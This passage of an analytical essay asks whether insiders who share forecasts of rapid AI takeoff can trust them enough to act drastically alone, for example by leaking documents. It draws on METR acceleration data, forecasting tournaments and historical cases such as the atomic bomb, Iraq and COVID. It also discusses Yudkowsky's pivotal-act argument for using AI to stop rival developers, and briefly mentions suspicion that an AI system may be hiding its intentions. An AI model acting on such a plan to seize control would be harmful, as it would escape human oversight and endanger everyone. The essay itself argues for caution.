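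The remaining obstacles are harder to assess. One theoretical paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, but Chan and colleagues have no data on which tasks those would be. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and they found no direct evidence on how much that would slow progress. They think AI does not yet help with research enough to cause an explosion but is probably getting close.

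### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the estimate that changed many forecasts in November 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

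The forum writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Anthropic showed no such jump in 2024, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later, in which case each company sped up once and AI agents need not have caused either speed-up.

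METR's findings partly fit this explanation. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, and the smaller speed-up across all companies is what we would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. But METR also concluded that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration, after seeing internal evidence that nostalgebraist has not seen.

The newest evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about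 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Part of that ratio reflects how slow the earlier period was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and released two years of ordinary human research at once. gw considers this the default explanation, to be replaced only by a better one. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms.

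According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. Averaged over the whole period, loss fell by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate. If gw is right, the decline should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI is causing the acceleration, it should continue or get steeper.

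Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In 2026, loss may also have shifted without a matching shift in capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices don't show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

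Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Anthropic's curve reduces the concern about OpenAI's small sample, but both companies may have benefited from the same recent methods.

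### How many separate lines of evidence?

Many forecasts and analyses reuse these results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that naively extrapolating METR's assessment of Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's loss data. METR's collection of short *Notes* includes a model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99% of AI research will be automated around 2032. Kwa built it by simplifying the model of the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Lifland work.

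| Analysis | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, on r | Ho and Whitfill's historical estimates and a doubling time from Ho and Denain |
| Chan and colleagues, on automating months-long projects by mid-2028 | METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete |
| Kwa's forecast | The AI Futures Project's model |
| The AI Futures Project's dates of November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
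| Cotra | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Cotra, Denain and Cunningham | OpenAI's loss data |
| Larsen and colleagues | OpenAI's loss data |

The seven analyses draw on about four bodies of data: the history of AI research, METR's task lengths, Anthropic's internal records and OpenAI's losses. An error in one wouldn't necessarily affect the others, so together they provide more evidence than a single report. But three of them track the same few companies' models over the same few years, so a one-off improvement could show up in several.

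Something like this seems to have happened in 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that its index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast that April, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths that October. Reasoning models may have raised both measures, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, three accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which did not accelerate, allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained for.

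The forecasts share people as well as data. Ho helped produce both of the estimates behind Chan and colleagues' calculation and commented on their draft. Denain worked on the doubling time and on METR's analysis of OpenAI's losses. Ryan Greenblatt commented on Chan and colleagues' draft and helped Cotra with modelling, and Cotra also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland. Cotra and Kokotajlo represented two separate clusters of opinion in the 2022 survey of deference. Comments from a rival can catch mistakes, but forecasters who review one another's work are less independent than their different employers suggest.

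Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and think the case for earlier AGI is stronger because all three have shifted in that direction. But the approaches may not be fully independent, since survey respondents and market traders can read the published models, and everyone sees the same new AI systems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also find that forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and that influential models lack independent validation. They report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

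### Twenty-two authors and one argument

Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, many from outside the AI safety community. They include the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. If they had each investigated the question separately, their agreement would be very strong evidence.

They all signed the same argument, which is older than the community; the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. An economist can check whether the growth model makes sense, and a computer scientist can check whether AI systems could plausibly do the research. By Goldman's test, their agreement is some evidence for the argument, because people with different training might have spotted different flaws. But the estimates of r still come from Ho and Whitfill, and having 22 people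 sign doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

Some of the authors were also less independent of each other than their job titles suggest. Seven of the 22, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had already co-written a 2024 article on extreme risks from AI. Three work at least partly for OpenAI or Anthropic, which gives them better information but also a stake in the subject. One of them, Pachocki, later published OpenAI's loss data. The author list also leaves out anyone who read a draft and declined to sign.

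The paper also makes a modest claim, that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent attention. Someone could accept that while giving an explosion a 10% chance. An employee who treats the 22 names as support for an imminent takeoff would be overstating the paper's claim.

### Asking insiders and outsiders the same questions

Asking insiders and outsiders the same questions is one way to separate their views. In a small pilot published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. This meant a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute, which combines more computing power and better algorithms.

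| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each of four extreme social events | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The superforecasters accounted for almost all of the convergence under the condition about month-long projects, while the experts' median hardly changed. This suggests that the groups had originally disagreed mostly about what AI would be able to do, and that the superforecasters largely accepted that AI capable of doing research would speed up progress. The groups didn't converge under every condition, though. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

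Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about social effects, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a year in which the world's energy consumption doubles or halves, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought rapid progress implied AGI, followed by enormous changes in energy use. Superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such extremes.

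In the earlier example, the drastic step was worth +4 in a fast takeoff only because it might avert a catastrophe. A superforecaster who came to expect a fast takeoff might still doubt that it would lead to catastrophe, and so doubt that the step was worth +4. Even if it was, the experts' 20% estimate is below the one-in-three probability needed to justify the step.

With so few participants, the medians could easily have been different. The experts weren't representative of AI researchers, and on several questions participants disagreed by factors of a thousand or more. The pilot also predates METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which might have changed both groups' answers.

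In an earlier study, the two sides had much more time to persuade each other. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, work together for eight weeks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried group. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

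The worried group and the sceptics both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

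The study also found a sign that members of each group rely on one another's judgement. One of the most informative things participants could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind by trusted people would signal important new information. Relying on peers this way is reasonable for each person, but it means that sceptics' errors can be correlated, just as insiders' can.

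### Which group has been more accurate

The best record of forecasts by both groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. By 2025, the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

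On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
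| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are correlated, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. If they were separate pieces of evidence, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If they amount to only one piece of evidence, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between, so the record supports the experts on AI progress but doesn't show that they are right about takeoff.

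Most of the superforecasters probably count as outside judges, but their habit of expecting little change led many of them to be wrong in the same direction when AI changed quickly. That habit works well on most questions, and in the tournament a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. The academics in the 2025 interviews may have a similar bias toward expecting little change.

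Experts shared an error on climate technology, where they also expected more change than the superforecasters did. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. People who specialise in a technology may tend to expect too much of it, though AI may so far have been an exception.

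Forecasters inside the AI safety community have also erred towards speed. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forum commenter named tdko compared it with the faster of the curves behind *AI 2027*. GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% reliability, while the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time of METR's task lengths since 2024 at about three months. At that rate, AI would have reached four hours around the middle of 2026, half a year later than on the curve. Six months matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to act before a deadline, but the error is small compared with the one superforecasters made on the mathematics olympiad.

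Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't tell us whom to trust about the long term, because in the tournament it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. The next large set of answers is due in 2030, which is too late to help anyone who expects a takeoff in 2027. The institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly, which would show whether they keep erring in the same direction and whether they all change their minds at the same time.

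Until then, we should give outsiders' forecasts extra weight for their independence but correct for their bias towards slowness. On the four AI questions from 2022, the experts' average probability was 2.5 times the superforecasters'. In the 2025 pilot, which had different people and questions, the experts' 20% was also 2.5 times the superforecasters' 8%. If the superforecasters were still underestimating AI progress by about as much as before, their 8% is weak evidence against the experts' 20%. The same correction may not apply to their doubts about social effects, which depend on how fast technology changes the physical world. The closest comparison available is the climate questions, where the superforecasters' caution brought them nearer to the truth.

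## Historical cases of drastic action on a shared belief

In several historical cases, people acted on a close-knit group's belief that a danger was real and urgent, and we now know whether that belief was true. The cases differ in who had the power to act, which sources the believers shared, and whether anyone outside the group checked the belief.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had written. The letter warned that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had already begun research.

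Szilard couldn't build a bomb alone, and the government he needed was slow to move. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that the government's first grant was $6,000 and that it had spent only about $300,000 by November 1941. So this is not a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. But few people outside nuclear physics could judge the danger, so officials depended on the physicists' estimate.

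By the summer of 1942, American scientists agreed that Germany was ahead, though their estimates of its lead ranged from six months to three years. They relied on several reports. Colleagues returning from Europe in 1939 described a large effort in Berlin to separate uranium isotopes. A German physicist had published articles on the uses of fission. Peter Debye, who had run the leading physics institute in Berlin, said he had been forced out and that every German expert on atomic physics was now passing through the institute. British sources reported that Germany was making a material from Norwegian heavy water that seemed useful only for a reactor.

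These reports came from different people, but they were mostly evidence that Germany was interested in fission and had the means to study it. They contained little information about how far the Germans had got. One rumour, that Germany had already achieved a chain reaction, was false. Szilard had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist.

The scientists also shared a background. Many leaders of the American project had trained in Germany and thought German physics was the best in the world. They knew Werner Heisenberg personally. Several had begged him to stay when he toured the United States in 1939, and his refusal alarmed them all.

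On 22 June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that he didn't see how the United States could catch up with the Germans unless they had overlooked something. That month, the German scientists decided that separating isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war, and 200 to 300 million on rockets.

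Houghton nevertheless considers the fear reasonable. Germany had captured Europe's most productive uranium mine, its only working heavy-water plant and two of its best laboratories. An independent judge with the same information might well have been afraid too. The evidence was misleading, like the innocent person's hair at the crime scene in Dietrich and List's jury example.

### What the Alsos mission found

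In 1943 the U.S. government gave General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, control of atomic intelligence, partly because the scientists had failed to collect much themselves. His Alsos mission followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German laboratories and papers. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, was hardly an outside judge, since he was an old friend of Heisenberg's and had shared the general opinion of him, but the mission gave him new evidence. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, it captured documents in Strasbourg that proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors, as Goudsmit recalls in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

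The Manhattan Project went on. Its purpose had gradually changed from deterring Germany to building a weapon for first use, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The scientists' original motive had nothing to do with Japan; the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls in IEER's *Always the Target* that they never worried about a Japanese bomb.

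Rotblat had begun to doubt the German threat, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut to a bomb, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*. Once he learned that they had given up, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes why other scientists stayed on the project. Most often they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

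The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone, and the official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues could see that he had left but not why. In laboratory experiments, this condition produces information cascades. The fact that his colleagues stayed is therefore poor evidence that they had weighed the news about Germany and disagreed with him.

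Rotblat's departure was also unusually safe, because if he had been wrong about Germany, the Allies would have lost one physicist. An employee who resigns over a belief about AI takes the same kind of risk, but one who publishes confidential documents exposes everyone else to the consequences of a mistake.

This doesn't settle whether Szilard was wrong to urge a bomb project in 1939, since even a modest chance of a nuclear-armed Hitler might have justified it. But the popular story of a close race is false, as Wellerstein (2016) points out in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*. He thinks the American case is the odd one. The Germans judged that a bomb wasn't worth the risk and expense, and they didn't fear the Allies the way the Allies feared them. He also doubts that the Allies would have changed course if Heisenberg had told Niels Bohr in 1941 that Germany wasn't building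 a bomb, because few people would have believed it without proof.

Communities of experts can also underestimate a threat. After the Second World War, American scientists, intelligence officers and politicians agreed that the Soviet Union couldn't have an atomic bomb before 1953. It tested one in 1949. Houghton blames analysts who had little information from the Soviet Union and mostly speculated.

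### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles or programmes. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, investigated the failure, and its *Case Study* of Iraq calls the agencies' assessments "all wrong".

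Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon factories came from one man, an Iraqi in Germany code-named Curveball, who had made it up. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he told his story to German intelligence, which passed reports to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed translations to the CIA. The CIA never spoke to him, and the only American official who had met him before the war wasn't sure he was who he said he was.

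Curveball's story had passed through three agencies in two countries by the time Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations in February 2003. Powell said that other sources had corroborated it. His speech also used information from a second source whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Curveball also influenced assessments of subjects on which he had claimed no inside knowledge.

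The commission found that daily reports on one topic gave the president the impression that they confirmed one another, even when they all came from the same source. This is correlation neglect, with much higher stakes than in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment.

The way analysts tested Curveball made the problem worse. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Prados describes a similar attitude at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which held that a source was valid if his information matched other material. By Goldman's test, such agreement adds no support for those beliefs, because a fabricator who tells people what they expect to hear will match their beliefs whether they are true or false.

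The original suspicion was sensible. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had deceived inspectors, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the agencies were shocked to learn how much of its nuclear programme they had missed. The commission faults them only for coming to presume that the hypothesis was true, not for forming it. According to a separate review published by the CIA, the analysis also relied heavily on information from before late 1998.

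Analysts then treated even contrary evidence as support for their presumption. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies decided that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996, but when Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. People who expect an AI takeover could make the same mistake if they treated an AI system's good behaviour as proof that it was hiding its intentions.

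Outside checks were available before the invasion, unlike in the atomic case, where the decisive evidence came five years after Szilard's letter. UN inspectors were in Iraq and weren't finding the weapons, and the US Energy Department disputed the claim about the tubes. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* points out that both were right. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said he had warned his superiors that Curveball was probably a fabricator. The agency's director and deputy director denied hearing any such warning.

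The decision to invade Iraq in 2003 partly resembles the unilateralist's curse. Other major intelligence services also mistakenly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but governments that shared this belief disagreed about whether to go to war. France and Germany opposed the invasion, while the United States valued it most and had the means to invade without them.

It is harder to say how far shared error caused the war. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had left out claims of such pressure, and quoted the commission's admission that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". If leaders had already decided to invade, a better estimate might have changed only the justification. The commission also warned against judging in hindsight,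 since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons programs.

### Early warnings about COVID-19

In early 2020, many people in effective altruism and the rationalist community (the readers and writers around LessWrong) took the new coronavirus seriously while many officials still played it down. They have since cited this as evidence of their good judgment.

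In late January, Matthew Barnett's *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) estimated a greater than 2% chance that the outbreak would kill more than 50 million people within a year, and urged effective altruists to prepare. Barnett had hesitated to write it because hardly anyone on respectable forums was predicting anything big. Two friends persuaded Barnett that people were silent because they had no model of the outbreak, not because they had one that predicted safety.

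The best-known warning, *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), came a month later. It compared the public to people in an experiment who stay in a room filling with smoke because nobody else gets up. It attributed its warning to less fear of looking foolish, rather than to expertise or special information. One reader commented that belonging to the community probably helped more than any skill it taught, because worrying no longer felt strange among other dissenters. A shared view can thus make people more accurate by helping them reject a larger group's error.

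Members of the community disagreed. In the comments on Barnett's post, one person offered to bet at even odds that confirmed deaths would stay below 10,000 in 2020, but there were more than 1.8 million. Another calculated that the virus would kill about one person in 67, and someone bet £500 against £50 that this was at least ten times too high. The sceptic was right, as about 2 million people had died a year later. Since members were wrong in both directions, much of their error was individual rather than shared.

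Whether the community was early depends on the comparison. The forum writer Yarrow, in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, sets its posts beside other events:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | In a poll, 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that leading experts expect a pandemic |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control warns of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
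| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | *Seeing the Smoke* appears on LessWrong |

Yarrow's conclusion that the story of an early call is a myth seems too strong. The timeline covers posts on LessWrong, so it leaves out Barnett's warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, private preparations, and discussion on Twitter. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited rationalists with convincing him that the country had to change its policy. But as one commenter replied, this may show that a powerful man listened to them, not that they knew more than others who were saying the same thing.

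Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher long involved in effective altruism, gave a more balanced verdict in April 2020. He thought many members of the community had been well ahead of most non-experts, but that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the community's discussions. He found much of what members said about policy ignorant and overconfident, and recommended that they consult textbooks and epidemiologists first.

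The insiders were right about the danger, and in February 2020 they could have found many specialists who had never read LessWrong and agreed with them. The experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned about AI have not reached similar agreement.

The response also made sense even at a low probability. *Seeing the Smoke* estimated that a month of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost $100. If having them in a pandemic is worth $10,000, buying them makes sense at any probability above 1%, so Barnett's 2% was enough. The drastic step in the earlier example needed a probability above one in three. Most of the food would also still be edible if the pandemic never came.

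### Companies founded to get there first

The founders of OpenAI wrote down much of their reasoning, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company later made some of their emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He argued that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

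Altman and Musk had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the year before that email. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky thought founding it was a terrible mistake. People can therefore take the same belief about a danger from the same writer and draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

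The founders soon applied the argument to each other. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled AGI, and objected that the structure he wanted could make him that dictator. Musk left the board in 2018 and later started his own AI company.

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Its published constitution for its AI model Claude describes the company's position as a calculated bet. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

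The two companies' stated reasons are very similar, and both combine a belief that powerful AI was coming with a belief that it would be safer in the founders' own hands. The first belief has held up well, but the second is much harder to check, and founders are poor judges of it. If several groups each start a company because they think they would be the safest, at most one of them can be right. No outsider had to agree before any of these companies began, and investors who expect a profit are not a check on safety.

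Each new company may also make the first belief more likely to be true, because it adds money, researchers and pressure to move quickly. In this respect, the AI companies are closer to a real race than the Manhattan Project was.

The founders had other motives, including scientific ambition, money and distrust of particular people, and their statements may make their reasons look tidier than they were. No one can know what would have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google might have kept a long lead and used it to be careful, or it might have faced no pressure to publish safety research.

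### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky drew a more extreme conclusion from similar premises in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in June 2022. He argued that the first group able to build dangerously powerful AI can't make the world safe by choosing not to build it, because several others will have the same ability within a couple of years. Building only a weak, harmless system doesn't help either, because someone else will build a stronger one. He concluded that some actor must use AI to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. He called this a pivotal act, and he thought no AI weak enough to be safe without further work could carry one out.

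The researcher Andrew Critch had criticised the idea two months earlier, in a post on the negative consequences of "pivotal act" intentions. Critch argued that a company that plans to shut down its rivals by force gives them good reason to fear it, so they will race harder and share less. The company's own staff may also find it difficult to trust one another. Critch also rejected the assumption that one group has to do everything. A company could demonstrate the danger to the world and leave governments and other institutions to impose limits, which they could do with more legitimacy.

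Critch's alternative depends on institutions responding in time. People who expect a takeoff lasting weeks will doubt that institutions can do so, but if they expect it to last five years, they will consider the pivotal act needlessly dangerous. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how fast people expect takeoff to be, and the community may share a mistaken forecast.

The plan is also very vulnerable to the curse. Suppose five groups could each attempt a pivotal act, and each must judge whether its own AI is safe enough to use. The first to try will tend to be the group that most overrates its system's safety. If they all rely on the same safety tests, a flaw in those tests could mislead all five, and waiting for a second group to agree would offer little protection. Yudkowsky's pessimism is a reason not to act here, because he thought nobody was close to being able to trust such a system.

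### Individuals who have acted

People who expect an AI catastrophe have so far taken some drastic steps whose burden falls mainly on themselves. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Unlike Rotblat, he was free to explain his reasons, and others could examine them.

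In September 2025, The Verge and other outlets reported on hunger strikes outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The strikers said the race to build ever more powerful AI endangered everyone's lives. The London protester, Michaël Trazzi, asked DeepMind's chief executive to commit to releasing no more frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Several companies would have to agree to such a halt, so Trazzi couldn't bring it about by acting alone on his forecast.

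### Which cases people remember

These cases can show how a shared belief leads to action, but not how often such beliefs are wrong, because failures are better documented. Governments set up commissions to investigate disasters, but rarely to investigate an intelligence estimate that was roughly right or a precaution that worked so well that it later looked unnecessary.

Suppose 100 close-knit groups act on a shared belief, and 80 of the beliefs are true. If historians cover half of the mistakes but only 5% of the successes, they will describe ten mistakes and four successes. A reader would conclude that such groups are wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

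Communities, by contrast, favor their successes when they tell their own history. Rationalists remember early 2020 partly because it makes them look good, and a commenter on Yarrow's post wanted similar audits of the community's other celebrated predictions, including those about cryptocurrency and AI progress. Barnett observed that many doomsayers are always wrong. A group that issues twenty warnings and remembers only the one that came true will overrate itself as much as the historians' readers underrate it.

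Groups that held a mistaken belief and did nothing drastic about it are the hardest to find. If five people nearly leaked documents in some earlier panic but decided against it, they probably told nobody. A fairer sample would have to start from warnings that groups recorded before anyone knew which would come true.

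## Rules for someone considering drastic action alone

An employee who has to decide this month whether to leak documents can't wait for a better historical record. Philosophers and forum writers have proposed several rules for people in this position. Each rule corrects some kinds of error but not others.

### Ask colleagues

The simplest rule is to ask the other people who could take the step and go along with the majority. An employee who has misread a table will probably find out by asking, but a vote won't correct an error the whole group shares, because colleagues who trust the same forecast will tend to vote the same way.

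Collective restraint has worked at least once on a large scale. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But those scientists could discuss their research openly, whereas five employees with confidential documents may not know who else has copies, and asking around could expose the plan.

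Polling also works badly if people hide their doubts. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with panels of AI advisers, one dissenting adviser was enough to weaken the majority's influence and make people reconsider. Colleagues may affect each other differently, but it seems sensible to hear from dissenters first. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) describes a longer-term harm of going along with a group. People rarely need independent judgment in familiar situations, so a group that rewards approval may let that judgment decay and then lack it when something new happens. Employees who comply with a vote they disagree with should therefore keep explaining why they disagree.

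### Raise the bar for action

Another rule is for the employee to act only if the step looks much better than doing nothing. This corrects for the chance that the employee is the most optimistic of several people, but it means missing some good steps. The jury and auction experiments suggest that people partly correct for this without being told to, but often too little in larger groups.

A threshold for acting can protect against shared error, though the one Bostrom and colleagues calculated does not. Suppose drastic steps are usually harmful, their values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's error also has a standard deviation of 1. Someone judging alone should act only on an estimate above 1. A very large group with independent errors can act whenever its average estimate is above zero. If the group's errors have a correlation of ρ, its average estimate has to be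 above ρ.

A like-minded group should therefore require a higher average estimate before acting, even though each member has less reason to fear being an outlier. This rule is hard to apply because nobody has measured ρ or how often drastic steps turn out badly.

### Say whom you are deferring to

Clarke (2022) suspects in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that few people who state a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive have worked it out for themselves. People may be treating each other's forecasts as new evidence when all of them come from the same ten or so people. Clarke suggests saying where a forecast comes from. For example, someone might say that they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they put their own numbers into a published model after thinking for half an hour.

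This rule depends on the idea of an independent impression. The forum entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that it had no generally accepted name. People who follow the rule tell others their independent impression, but make decisions using a separate estimate that also takes other people's views into account.

The rule prevents a group from counting one person's forecast several times, but people who read the same essays can still form independent impressions that share a mistake. The rule is also hard to follow. One commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that when somebody gives technical reasons for an AI timeline, listeners may believe the reasons have persuaded them when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. There seems to be no study of whether communities that follow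 this rule make better forecasts.

### Count sources instead of people

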